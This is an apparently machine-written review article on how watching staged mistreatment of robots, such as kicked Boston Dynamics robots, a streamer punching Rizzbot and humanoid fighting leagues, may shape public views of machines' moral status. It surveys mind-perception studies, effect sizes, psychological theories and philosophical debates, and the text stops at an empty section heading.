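# How watching staged mistreatment of machines affects public views of AI moral status

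## Staged mistreatment of machines and the terms used to study it

Staged mistreatment of machines is harm or humiliation of a robot or other artificial system that people perform or film for viewers. Engineers kick walking robots to show how well they keep their balance, streamers punch humanoids to amuse viewers, and promoters stage robot prize fights for live crowds. Researchers in human–robot interaction, the field that studies how people behave around robots, began running experiments on "robot abuse" in the mid-2000s. Most of that work concerns immediate reactions, and lasting effects are harder to establish. Viewers might come to attribute more feeling to machines, or less, and this might or might not affect their views on how to treat future AI systems.

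### The videos

The best-known examples come from Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes the dog-like robot Spot and the humanoid Atlas. In February 2015 it released footage of people kicking Spot as it walked between office cubicles, to show that the robot could stay upright. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) report in *I saw it on YouTube!* that so many people protested on Twitter that PETA, the animal-rights organisation, felt it had to comment. PETA said it would not lose sleep over the incident, but that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate". Two later films, from 2016 and 2018, showed a man with a hockey stick pushing Atlas and getting in the way of a dog-like robot as it tried to open a door.

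Tolj, Neef and Bruno (2026), in *Sympathy as a Lens for Human–Robot Interaction*, list 13 YouTube videos of people mistreating real robots, which they collected in May 2025. Together the 13 had about 113 million views. Five of them show the range:

| Video | Uploaded | What happens | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Watch robot dog 'Spot' run, walk...and get kicked" (a news channel's copy) | February 2015 | A man kicks Spot | 485,449 |
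| "Atlas, The Next Generation" | February 2016 | A man pushes a humanoid with a hockey stick | 40,738,208 |
| "Testing Robustness" | February 2018 | A man obstructs a dog-like robot | 34,215,515 |
| "Delivery Robot Looted: Austin Got Robbed" | July 2023 | An adult verbally and physically abuses a food-delivery cart | 10,503,655 |
| "Kai Cenat & Fanum Bully $70,000 Robot!" | January 2025 | Streamers kick and mock a humanoid in a private home | 18,485,213 |

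The delivery-cart clip is one of six on the list from Film The Robots LA, a channel that specialises in such clips. In most of the six, someone follows a cart along the pavement and insults it; in another, a half-dressed person straddles one. Together, the six had 18 million views. The streamers' clip lasts 15 seconds and comes from a fan account.

One person can account for several views of a video, and the 2015 row leaves out views of Boston Dynamics' own upload. The Atlas film also shows the robot doing ordinary tasks. The total doesn't show how common these videos are, because Tolj and colleagues looked for ones with large audiences, using searches such as "robot abuse" and "robot kicked". Their searches found no clips of people abusing NAO or Pepper, two commonly used social robots, or very lifelike machines such as Sophia.

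On 16 September 2025, the streamer IShowSpeed (Darren Jason Watkins Jr.) hosted Rizzbot, a joke-telling humanoid robot in a cowboy hat with its own social-media following. According to Asia Business Daily's *Influencer Sued for $1 Million After Assaulting Robot Influencer*, the two mocked each other's looks, the robot made an obscene gesture, and Watkins punched it in the face and choked it. Fox 7 Austin's *Rizzbot vs IShowspeed* reports that the stream drew more than 780,000 views and that somebody called the police. Social Robotics, the company behind Rizzbot, then sued for $1 million. The company alleges that the robot can no longer walk properly and that its viewership has dropped, according to NDTV's *YouTuber IShowSpeed Sued For Allegedly Causing "Significant Damages" To Viral Humanoid Rizzbot*.

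Comedy skits in which people abuse pretend robots, calling them "clankers", also spread in 2025, and robot fighting became a touring show. China's state broadcaster put on a humanoid kickboxing night in Hangzhou in May 2025, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot fighting leagues, explained*. In July 2026 the robot maker EngineAI opened a league in Shenzhen for 32 teams, all using its 1.73-metre T800 model. One robot lost its head in the opening bout and kept punching, which the organisers presented as proof of durability, according to *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on* (Zhang, 2026). The T800s reached Riyadh in September for an event that *Humanoid robots fight it out in Riyadh* (Martin, 2026) calls the first of its kind outside China. Human operators controlled the fighters there, and the organiser plans stops in eight cities, according to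 Xinhua's *Humanoid robots battle in inaugural CyberHero event in Riyadh* (2026).

Also in September 2026, the YouTuber Frankie LaPenna fought three humanoids from the startup REK in a cage in San Francisco. LaPenna beat two of them, and videos of the event passed 10 million views, according to the Los Angeles Times report quoted in Slashdot's *'Human Vs. Robot' Cage Match Was Illegal, Says California* (2026). California's athletic commission ordered REK to stop. The commission's letter, which TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026) describes, is based on rules about unlicensed contests "involving any human".

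A prize fight may not count as mistreatment, since the machines trade blows under rules and LaPenna's opponents hit back hard. Experimenters have mostly shown people a human hurting a robot that doesn't fight back. One of the main findings in this area is the harm-made mind, in which people credit a seemingly mindless victim with more mind once someone harms it on purpose. That effect depends on a deliberate wrongdoer. Results from these experiments therefore apply only loosely to the fighting leagues.

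HitchBOT was a hitchhiking robot, about three feet tall with pool noodles for arms, built by David Harris Smith and Frauke Zeller. It crossed Canada and parts of Europe by getting rides from strangers. Two weeks and 300 miles into a trip across the United States in 2015, someone tore off its head and arms and left it in a Philadelphia street, as Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* recounts. Thousands of people expressed sympathy, and Küster and colleagues note that some apologised to the robot directly on Twitter. This was vandalism, not staged mistreatment, and the public learned of it from the wreck and from the news. They also already knew hitchBOT as a likeable traveller. The episode is therefore good evidence that people can grieve for a machine, but it provides almost no evidence about how watching the harm affects them.

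### What people count as harming a robot

In *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks (2021) studied what people count as mistreating a robot, beyond obvious cases such as kicking. She surveyed 442 US residents, chosen to match the population roughly on sex, race, age and politics. Each watched a video of a robot introducing itself as Ray, which was either human-like, a six-legged spider or a plain one-eyed machine. They then wrote short stories about how a person might treat Ray well or badly, and Banks sorted the stories into themes.

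Physical attack was the most common kind of harm, with 131 mentions. It included smashing, kicking and throwing the robot into the rubbish, as well as pushing it to its limits. One participant imagined putting a bag on Ray "to stress her motor functions", which is similar to what the man with the hockey stick does to Atlas. Verbal attack had 54 mentions and included threats, insults and mockery ("call it names, like can opener or microwave"). Objectifying had 51 mentions. In these stories a person treats Ray as a thing, telling it that it is "just a robot", shoving it out of the way or selling its parts for scrap. The person need not wish to hurt Ray, and may well believe that Ray cannot be hurt. One story about betrayal describes staged mistreatment, in which somebody films a vehicle blasting Ray to bits and puts the video on social media.

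Banks's categories describe well what Americans can imagine as harm to a robot, but the counts don't show how many Americans think a robot really can be harmed. Banks randomly assigned only about a quarter of the participants to write about harm, and the prompt presupposed that Ray had a "physical, mental or emotional well-being" to disregard. Banks also excluded answers that rejected the premise entirely.

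### Moral status and moral patients

A being has moral status if it is owed moral consideration for its own sake. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, and a moral agent is one that can do wrong. An adult human is both, while a baby is only a patient.

Banks separates three questions about robots that are easy to confuse. Whether a robot can be a moral patient depends on facts about it, such as whether it feels pain. Whether people ought to treat it as one is an ethical question. Whether people do see it as one is a psychological question, and Banks calls this perceived moral patiency. Studies of audiences can answer only the psychological question, so viewers' pity or laughter does not show whether Atlas is sentient.

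Consideration can also be indirect. PETA objected to the idea of the violence, and Rizzbot's owner went to court over a damaged asset and a lost audience, but neither said that anyone had wronged the robot. Someone who tells a researcher that it is wrong to kick Spot may also be thinking of the kicker's character or the repair bill. A looser term, moral concern, is therefore useful for how much people say or show that a being's treatment matters, whatever their reasons.

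### Agency and experience

Much of the evidence on robots and moral status involves mind perception, meaning the mental capacities that people attribute to a being, whether or not it has them. The standard account comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), an online study in which 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. Respondents compared 13 characters: a fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and a robot named Kismet. Each survey had one question, such as which of two characters is more capable of feeling pain, and respondents answered it for all 78 possible pairs on a five-point scale. Eighteen of the surveys covered mental capacities, and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent would sooner save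 from destruction.

The respondents were a convenience sample of web users, 64% female, 78% white and 70% Christian. The *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reproduces the blurb they read about Kismet, a research robot of the time. The friendly blurb describes a "sociable" robot that picks up social signals and responds with gaze, facial expression, posture and "vocal babbles".

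Gray and colleagues then found that they needed only two underlying dimensions to explain 97% of the variance in how the characters ranked across the 18 capacities. They named one experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and similar feelings, and the other agency, which covers self-control, morality, memory, planning and communication. Experience accounted for 88% of the variance and agency for 8%.

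Adult humans scored highest on both agency and experience, and the dead woman scored low on both, according to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007). God was rated high on agency and low on experience, while the fetus and the man in a vegetative state were rated low on agency and middling on experience. As Küster and colleagues summarise the finding, the robot differed from humans more on experience than on agency; people readily accept that a robot plans or remembers, but are much slower to accept that it feels.

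The two dimensions, agency and experience, are linked to different moral judgments. The more agency respondents saw in a character, the more they thought it deserved punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). The more experience they saw in it, the more it would pain them to harm it (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). Gray and colleagues concluded that agency goes with responsibility and experience with rights. On that view, a robot like Kismet, with some agency but little experience, has some basis for being blamed and little for being protected. However, the question about harm asked how painful the act would be for the respondent, which is close to seeing the victim as a moral patient but not the same.

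The 88% and the 8% describe the analysis's two initial axes. The first is the axis along which the characters differ most, and the second is fitted to the differences that remain. The analysis then rotates both axes so that each capacity lies as close as possible to one of them, and the labels "experience" and "agency" properly fit only the rotated axes. Squaring and averaging the supplement's figures for how strongly each capacity is tied to each rotated axis gives each dimension about 48%. The original percentages therefore do not mean that experience matters eleven times as much as agency. The 88% reflects that a character who scores high on one mental capacity tends to score high on nearly all of them.

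### Two dimensions, three, or one

Other researchers have reached different counts of the parts people see in a mind. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, object that Gray and colleagues had each person compare many characters on a single capacity. That method shows how people sort beings, but learning how they sort the parts of a mind requires asking the same person about many capacities of the same being.

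Weisman and colleagues asked about 40 capacities in four studies with about 200 to 430 participants each. Each person judged either a beetle or a robot in the first two studies, both in the third, and one of 21 entities, from a human adult to a stapler, in the fourth. The capacities fell into the same three clusters in every study. The "body" cluster includes hunger, pain, tiredness and fear. The "heart" cluster includes embarrassment, pride, guilt and telling right from wrong. The "mind" cluster includes remembering, seeing, detecting sounds and working toward a goal. When the researchers used the 2007 method instead, they found experience and agency again. Both results may therefore be right, with experience and agency describing how people compare creatures and the three clusters describing how they think about mental life.

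Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also finds three dimensions, but they group capacities differently. Affect is close to Gray and colleagues' experience dimension, while their agency dimension splits into moral and mental regulation (holding values, deliberating, choosing) and reality interaction (perceiving, knowing, communicating). Under some conditions Malle finds five dimensions, because affect splits into negative and positive feelings and moral regulation into moral and social cognition. Malle criticizes the original agency dimension for mixing different kinds of capacities, since memory and emotion recognition are not obviously agentic and several capacities loaded almost equally on both dimensions. In the 2007 loadings, for example, consciousness scores 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency.

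Some evidence also supports fewer dimensions. *Expanding the Mind Club*, a conference abstract, reports three studies with 270 people and 40 entities in which a single dimension explained 82 to 84% of the variance. This result is less surprising given that the first dimension in the 2007 data already explained 88%.

Experiments on abused robots still mostly use the terms "experience" and "agency", despite the dispute over them. An "experience" score may average fear, pleasure and personality, and a clip of someone kicking a robot could plausibly change answers about bodily pain but not answers about pride. Küster and colleagues asked about pain separately from other feelings, which makes their results easier to interpret than a single average.

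### Feeling as and feeling for

Many robot researchers call what they measure empathy. In the usage that Tolj and colleagues adopt from psychology, empathy is "feeling as" another being, so that one's own emotion resembles the other's. Sympathy is "feeling for" it, which means sorrow or concern from a certain distance. People often feel both for human victims, so the choice of term matters little. With a robot, people can feel sympathy without empathy, because sharing the robot's fear requires in some way regarding it as afraid, while feeling sorry for it requires much less.

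Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, reviews the questions researchers have asked participants. In a 2009 experiment on empathy toward robots of varying human-likeness, Riek and colleagues asked participants one question after each clip: "How sorry do you feel for the protagonist?" This question is about sympathy, almost by definition. Riek and colleagues had expected people who scored higher on a standard empathy questionnaire to respond more strongly, but those people did not. Quick finds this unsurprising because the questionnaire mostly concerns reading other people's feelings and handling social situations. A 2018 study by Ceh and Vanman measured "empathy" with two statements, that the scenario was sad and that the respondent "would have sympathy for someone in this situation". Malinowska, in *The Growing Need for Reliable Conceptual Analysis in HRI Studies*,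 also finds problems with how the field uses the word "empathy".

Quick also defends the stronger, philosophical claim that anyone who sympathises with a robot is already engaging with it as something that has experiences, and so grants it at least "minimal" moral standing. This seems doubtful as a prediction about survey answers. Quick allows that the sympathiser need only judge that the robot appears to suffer, and may revise that judgment. A viewer can wince when Spot stumbles, then remember that Spot is a machine and tell a pollster that nobody owes it anything. A high sympathy score therefore does not show that viewers believe the robot has moral status, and studies need to ask about that directly.

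### How to read an effect size

A result can be statistically detectable and still tiny. Tolj and colleagues, for example, tested whether the tone of 27,427 YouTube comments varied with the type of robot in the video. It did, and such a pattern would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the link was very weak, at 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that many comments, almost any difference will be statistically detectable. An effect size measures how large the difference is, and three such measures are common in this literature.

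Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For example, if people who saw a robot being harmed rate its capacity to feel at 2.5 on average on a seven-point scale, people who saw it unharmed rate it at 2.0, and the standard deviation is 1 point, then d is 0.5. With a d of 0.5, a randomly chosen person who saw the harm will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 64% of the time. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

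The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things move together. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, so the r of 0.85 between a character's experience and people's reluctance to harm it means they share about 72%. The correlation is high partly because Gray and colleagues calculated it across 13 characters, using averages over many respondents, and averaging removes most of the noise. Correlations across individual people are usually far lower, and 0.1 is considered small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.

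Partial eta squared is used in experiments that vary several things at once, such as the type of robot and whether someone hits it. It is the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains, after excluding the variation due to the others. Because of this exclusion, the same effect can produce a larger value in one design than in another, particularly when every participant sees every version. Values of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 are conventionally treated as small, medium and large. When a study compares two equal groups, d, r and partial eta squared can be converted into one another, so a d of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.24 and a partial eta squared of about 0.06.

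Smaller effects also take more participants to detect. Küster and colleagues calculated that they needed 172 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a medium effect, and recruited 160. Detecting a small effect (d = 0.2) with the same probability would take more than a thousand. The earlier studies of emotional responses to robots that Tolj and colleagues review had between 14 and 163 participants.

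## What theories predict about watching a machine being harmed

Psychologists have reason to expect several effects on people who watch a man kick the robot Spot on camera. Viewers may believe the robot feels pain, deny that it could, care a little less with each further clip, or learn something about how people treat robots. More than one of these effects can occur in the same audience, and some shift opinion in opposite directions. A study may therefore find no average change in opinion because two changes cancelled out.

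### Supplying a victim

*Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality* (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012) proposes the theory of dyadic morality, in which people understand every wrong through one mental template that pairs someone who intends harm with someone who suffers it. The template describes a typical case, and actual wrongs can depart from it. People can apply it even when no one really suffers, as long as they perceive a sufferer.

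When people see only a victim or only a culprit, they tend to fill in the other, which Gray, Young and Waytz call dyadic completion. Sometimes they start from the victim and look for a culprit, as when a court in medieval France tried and hanged a pig that had been found next to a dead child. Completion can also start from the culprit. In one experiment, participants found electric shocks of the same voltage more painful when someone gave them on purpose than when the shocks were accidental.

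On this account, a viewer who sees someone deliberately attack a robot would judge the attack wrong. Because a wrong seems to need a victim and the robot is the only candidate, the viewer would credit it with some capacity for pain, and might then credit it with other capacities, such as fear or planning. In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) sum up this sequence as "morality creates minds".

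The prediction therefore applies only to harm that viewers see as deliberate and wrong. Viewers should not start to see a mind in a delivery cart that rolls into a ditch by accident, or in Spot if they regard the kick as a routine engineering test. The same footage could change the views of people who find it cruel and leave everyone else's unchanged.

In a related theory, *Moral typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009) reports seven studies showing that people tend to see others either as doers of good and evil or as receivers of it. Doers seem less vulnerable to harm, and receivers seem less capable of acting. A kicked robot should therefore seem to gain experience and lose agency, while a fighting-league robot that punches back should seem less able to feel pain. The harm-made mind results only partly fit this account, because *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed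 intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the harmed robots gained both agency and experience.

### Denying that anyone was hurt

Someone who has caused harm can escape guilt by deciding that the victim lacks the mind needed to suffer, and so was not wronged. Psychologists call this dehumanisation, and Gray, Young and Waytz review several examples. In a 2010 experiment by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian, people whom the researchers had told to eat beef jerky then ascribed less mind to cows than people who had eaten cashews. In 2005, Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo compared prison guards, inmate support staff and executioners, and found that the executioners dehumanised inmates most.

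A viewer might laugh at or share a funny video of a robot being harmed, then feel some discomfort because the robot staggers much as a hurt animal would. The viewer could relieve that discomfort by deciding that a machine can't feel anything, and so attribute less mind to robots than before.

This account is weakest for people who merely come across a clip. Unlike the jerky eaters and the executioners, they have done nothing they might want to excuse. Gray, Young and Waytz similarly say that researchers have mostly found victim blaming when participants were uncomfortable or complicit. People with no part in a case of torture blamed the victims less when the victims suffered more. Denial of mind should therefore be strongest among viewers who cheered, paid or shared the clip, and experiments that assign uninvolved people to read about a robot will tend to miss it.

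The effect may also depend on how much mind the victim seemed to have beforehand. In four experiments, Ward and colleagues found that deliberate harm increased the mind people attributed to a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse. In a fifth, harm to conscious victims reduced the mind attributed to them. If the same pattern holds for machines, abuse could raise the standing of a crude robot and lower that of a future AI system that many viewers already believe is conscious. This is a loose extrapolation, since the conscious victims were people.

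Both processes can also occur in one viewer. Wieringa and colleagues suggest that viewers quickly and automatically see the robot as a victim, then attribute less mind to it when they reason more slowly. They cite earlier work in which participants saw more victims in distasteful but harmless acts when they had to answer quickly. Experimenters could test this for robots by randomly assigning viewers to respond within a few seconds or take as long as they like. Wieringa and colleagues also offer an explanation that has little to do with morality. Robots that seem to have emotions can be eerie, and people may deny those emotions to feel less uneasy. A drop in mind ratings therefore does not prove that viewers are excusing the harm.

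Dehumanisation can affect wrongdoers as well as victims, which is relevant to Rizzbot, the robot that traded insults with IShowSpeed before he punched it. Typecasting implies that people should see more agency in a robot that does harm, because it has become a doer. Swiderska and Küster (2020), in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, tested this in three experiments with between 112 and 129 participants each, using stories, still images and animations in which a robot attacked, helped or failed to help an elderly man. Harmful robots generally received lower mind ratings, as dehumanisation theory implies. Ratings of agency and consciousness fell in the stories, while ratings of experience fell in the images. Readers of the stories rated the intentionality of the attack at only 2.9 on a seven-point scale, against 2.4 for the accident.

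### Getting used to it

Desensitisation changes what viewers feel, but not necessarily what they believe about the robot. The first clip of someone beating a robot causes discomfort. When nothing bad follows, each new clip causes less, until the viewer watches calmly. People who rely on discomfort to notice that something is wrong may then stop noticing.

In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery describes a variant for people who mistreat robots themselves. Lifelike behaviour triggers a moral reaction, which gradually weakens in people who regularly suppress it. The equivalent for viewers would be repeatedly thinking "it's only a robot" as they wince. On Flattery's version, the people most at risk are those who are upset and override the reaction, whereas simple repetition could dull anyone's response.

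An experiment that shows each participant one clip can't test either version. Comparing heavy and light viewers wouldn't be a reliable test, because people who never minded such clips are more likely to keep watching them. Even a clear drop in emotion wouldn't show that viewers think machines matter less. Surgeons get used to blood without concluding that their patients matter less, and viewers might get used to robot abuse in the same way.

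### Learning what other people accept

Viewers may learn norms from how people behave around the robot. IShowSpeed performed for a large audience, and the man with the hockey stick acted as though he was doing an ordinary job. Viewers may infer from such cues that most people find this acceptable, and then treat robots the same way. Viewers who see others condemn the attack, or who condemn it themselves, may instead become more convinced that people shouldn't do this. The Rizzbot case included both kinds of cue, first the stream and then a lawsuit.

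Wieringa and colleagues found some evidence that people condemn those who harm robots. In two experiments, with 429 and 677 participants, people read about a Dr Richardson, who either stabbed a robot's sensors with a scalpel or regularly re-oiled its circuits. They rated how prosocial Richardson was, for example whether he tries to help others. The robot's attacker scored much lower, with a partial eta squared of 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.22 in the second, both large by convention. However, he was compared with someone who looked after the robot, so credit for kindness may account for part of the gap. Wieringa and colleagues also note that participants may simply dislike harmful acts in general. Judging the attacker harshly is also only the beginning of a norm, since it doesn't show that participants would behave differently or expect others to.

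Norm learning could change behaviour without changing anyone's view of robots. People can learn not to kick robots in public, as they learn not to spit indoors, without thinking they owe robots anything. Researchers studying moral status therefore need to ask viewers why they think an act is wrong.

The four theories can be tested against one another with different experiments:

| Theory | Expected change in viewers | What would support it | What would count against it |
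|---|---|---|---|
| Dyadic morality | They credit the robot with more pain | Deliberate harm raises pain ratings and accidental damage doesn't | Accidental damage raises ratings just as much |
| Dehumanisation | They credit it with less mind | Ratings fall most among viewers who enjoyed or joined in the abuse | Ratings fall equally among viewers with nothing to excuse |
| Desensitisation | They react less with each clip | People randomly assigned to more clips react less to a new one | Reactions stay the same, or weaken only for clips already seen |
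| Norm learning | They change their view of what others accept | The same clip has different effects when onlookers laugh and when they object | The onlookers' response makes no difference |

### Kant's dog and Darling's robots

Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether mistreating a robot can be wrong if the robot feels nothing. A common answer adapts Immanuel Kant's argument about animals. Kant held that only rational beings have moral status, so people owe animals nothing directly, even though animals feel. In his example, a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog, but he damages his own humanity, because someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

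Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, extends this argument to social robots, which are designed to interact with people. Darling argues that people easily become attached to machines with human, animal or merely lifelike features, and proposes legal protection for some of them, as Selinger recounts in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*. The protection would be for people's sake, because Darling doesn't think the robots themselves can be harmed.

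Flattery sets out the argument as follows. If people regularly treat sentient-like robots badly, they become more likely to treat humans badly. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly. So they ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly. The first premise is empirical, and Flattery knows of no study showing a causal link between mistreating robots and mistreating humans. The premise also concerns people who mistreat robots, while staged mistreatment involves a few attackers and a very large audience. Applying the argument to viewers requires assuming that watching cruelty hardens people as practising it does.

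### Johnson and Verdicchio's objection

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that comparisons with animals mislead people about the moral status of humanoid robots and about the effects of how people treat them. Their main reason is that animals suffer and robots don't. They also doubt that violence towards animals makes people violent towards each other, since farmers and abattoir workers use violence on animals in their jobs without carrying it over to people. Even if cruelty to robots did make people crueller, they point out, society could restrict robot design so that companies build robots that look less human and show no signs of suffering. Society can't redesign animals that way, so the case for banning cruelty to animals doesn't apply to robots.

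Flattery replies that the difference in suffering doesn't matter, because Kant's argument rests on what cruelty does to human habits, not on the animal's own suffering. A better objection, which Flattery attributes to Paula Sweeney, is that people think a dog yelps because it is in pain but don't think this about a robot, so smashing robots may not build a habit of hurting things that feel. Flattery answers that moral reactions depend more on behaviour than on considered belief. Nobody thought that Spot could suffer, and many viewers were upset anyway. Coghlan, Barbosa Neves and Waycott (2019), in *Abusing a robot won't hurt it*, similarly point out that people pity fictional characters without believing that the characters feel anything. They think that a robot that staggers, tries to flee and asks bystanders for help might produce stronger reactions than a fictional character.

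This reply shows that people react to robots they believe to be mindless. But Flattery's argument also requires that suppressing the reaction weakens it, and that reactions to humans then weaken too. Spot's viewers protested instead of suppressing their feelings, so they provide no evidence for either step.

In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher challenges the claim that robots can't suffer. He argues that behaviour is the best evidence of another being's feelings, because nobody can observe them directly. A robot that consistently behaved like a sentient animal should therefore get the same moral status, though this doesn't imply that current robots have it. Sharkey (2025), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, distinguishes pain from nociception, a reflex response to an unpleasant or harmful stimulus. If a robot pulls back when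 somebody hits it, that reaction alone doesn't show that it feels pain.

Danaher agrees that engineers could design robots to reduce any spillover from robot cruelty, but expects this to be difficult because people tend to see human qualities in anything that seems to act on its own. Flattery reaches a conclusion close to Johnson and Verdicchio's, that supporters of the Kantian argument have a reason to limit production of the robots they want to protect. Danaher also concedes that the animal comparison adds little to the claim about human cruelty, which needs evidence from robots. He expects such evidence to be hard to get, given how weak and disputed the findings on violent media are.

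### Cruelty as a sign of character

In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Robert Sparrow (2020) argues that cruelty to a robot can reveal a bad character even if it never changes how the person treats anyone else. One of his examples is a man who is polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. Sparrow suspects that most people would call this racist and wrong without knowing how the man treats other people.

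Sparrow sees no corresponding virtue in someone who pats a robot dog, takes it for walks and speaks to it kindly, and he offers two explanations for the asymmetry. The first is that people judge a hopelessly bungled murder attempt almost as harshly as a murder, but give much less credit to a hopelessly bungled attempt to help. The second is that virtue, in the Aristotelian tradition, requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding how the world works. A wise person would know that a robot can't benefit from kindness, but someone can be cruel without that understanding.

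Sparrow allows that someone who winces when a robot dog is kicked may be showing real kindness, because the reaction may come from concern for real dogs. A wince is therefore weak evidence that the viewer cares about robots. On his view, though, choosing to watch cruelty for pleasure may be a vice.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, disputes the asymmetry in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?* (2021). One of his arguments is that vice takes practical knowledge too, since anyone who sets out to hurt a robot must know where it is vulnerable. Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) ran the first experiment on the asymmetry in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*. They randomly assigned 146 US adults to one of ten levels of behaviour toward robots, from very bad to very good. Each participant read four short descriptions and rated first the virtue of the person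 in them, then how permissible the act was. Wang and colleagues found no asymmetry and concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty.

The main argument that praise and blame balance is weak. It rests on the finding that a cubic curve, which the researchers count as symmetrical, best fitted the relation between permissibility and virtue. But every cubic curve is symmetrical around its own midpoint, wherever that lies, so the shape alone doesn't show a balance. The three questions about permissibility also agreed poorly with one another, with a reliability of 0.288 against the usual minimum of 0.7. The virtue ratings are more persuasive. Averaged across the four virtues, the worst acts scored about 3.1 out of 10 and the best about 7.9, almost equally far from the scale's midpoint of 5.5.

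Sparrow could accept this result, because his claim is about how people ought to judge. Still, he says his intuition seems fairly widely shared, and Wang and colleagues' participants did not share it. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald take a middle position in *Sympathy for Dolores*. They hold that robots have no rights or intrinsic dignity, but that people should give them a form of moral consideration based on virtue and social recognition.

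### Status from relationships

Kant, Darling, Sparrow, and Johnson and Verdicchio treat moral status as depending on what a being is like in itself. Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who co-wrote the study of YouTube robot videos, reject this. Flattery summarises their case as being that philosophers disagree about which inner properties matter and what words such as "consciousness" mean, and that nobody can be certain which beings have these properties. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel conclude that moral status arises from how beings relate and respond to one another. In *Why Care About Robots?*, Coeckelbergh (2018) stresses the role of language and appearance in how moral status arises, including the words and gestures that people read as suffering, and recommends caution and patience over certainty about moral standing.

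This disagreement affects what a change in public opinion would mean. If moral status depends on inner properties, a video can make viewers' beliefs about a robot's status more or less accurate, but it can't change that status. If status depends on relationships, a culture of mocking robots could help determine what people owe them.

If moral status depends on how people relate to a being, as relational theories hold, those theories need some way to say that certain relationships are bad, because people have often related to other people as though they did not matter, and they were wrong. Wieringa and colleagues found that pain ratings vary with the person, the robot and the situation, but this doesn't settle whether relational theories are right. It shows that people's perceptions depend on context, which someone who thinks moral status depends on inner properties can readily accept.

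### Damage to character and changes in standing

The claim that these videos make viewers crueller is separate from the claim that they change how viewers see machines, though people often confuse the two. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The Kantian argument starts from the premise that robots have no moral status of their own, so proof that robot abuse hardens people would not show what viewers think robots deserve. A viewer could become more callous toward strangers without changing any opinion about robots, or come to believe that robots feel pain and be no kinder to anyone.

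To test whether watching damages viewers' character, researchers have to look at how viewers treat people or animals afterwards. To test whether it changes the moral standing viewers give machines, they have to ask viewers what they think machines can feel and what people owe them. Sparrow's claim about character requires neither test, because it concerns what enjoying cruelty reveals about a person, not its later effects.

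### From a video to the treatment of future AI

The worry about the moral standing of future AI depends on a chain of events. Someone has to watch a clip, feel something (or stop feeling it), form a new view of the machine's mind, and change their judgement of how people should treat it. That judgement then has to last and extend to AI systems that don't exist yet.

The chain from watching harm to moral concern can break at any point. Quick argues that sympathy involves judging that the harm is serious and that the victim is not to blame, so a viewer who thinks Rizzbot provoked the punch may feel none. Someone who winces at a kick to Spot may be thinking of dogs and draw no conclusion about Spot's mind. Even a viewer who credits the robot with slightly more pain may not judge its treatment differently. The 2007 mind survey found that people were more reluctant to harm characters they credited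 with more experience, but it compared very different characters. It can't show whether one person becomes more reluctant to harm a robot when their rating of it rises by half a point.

Whether the effect lasts is a separate problem. Wieringa and colleagues, for example, questioned participants as soon as they had finished reading, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted until the next day. Carrying the effect over to future AI systems may be harder still, because much of the reaction to abused robots depends on a body that staggers or falls, and those systems may not have one.

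An effect can fade quickly along such a chain. Suppose each of the five links is a correlation of 0.3, a medium effect, and the clip influences viewers only through these links. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between watching and the final attitude is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.002. If each link is instead 0.5, a large effect, the correlation is about 0.03, and researchers would need more than 8,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it.

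The calculation assumes that there are no shortcuts, but there may be some. Through norm learning, watching could change viewers' judgements about how to treat machines without changing what they feel or how much mind they perceive. The order also differs in dyadic completion, where viewers judge the act wrong before they attribute a mind to the victim. The direction of the effect is uncertain too. Dehumanisation and desensitisation would make viewers less concerned about AI systems, but if dyadic completion is stronger and its effects last, the same videos could make viewers more protective of them.

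## Laboratory studies of feelings and behaviour toward abused robots

Laboratory research on robot abuse mostly covers the first step in that chain, which is what people feel and do in the minutes after they see someone harm a robot or harm one themselves. Researchers have shown people a toy robot dinosaur being choked, had an actor bully a robot in front of participants who didn't know the abuse was staged, and given students a hammer to use on a robot. Participants usually felt some distress, but they still harmed the robot when an experimenter told them to.

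### The toy dinosaur and the brain scans

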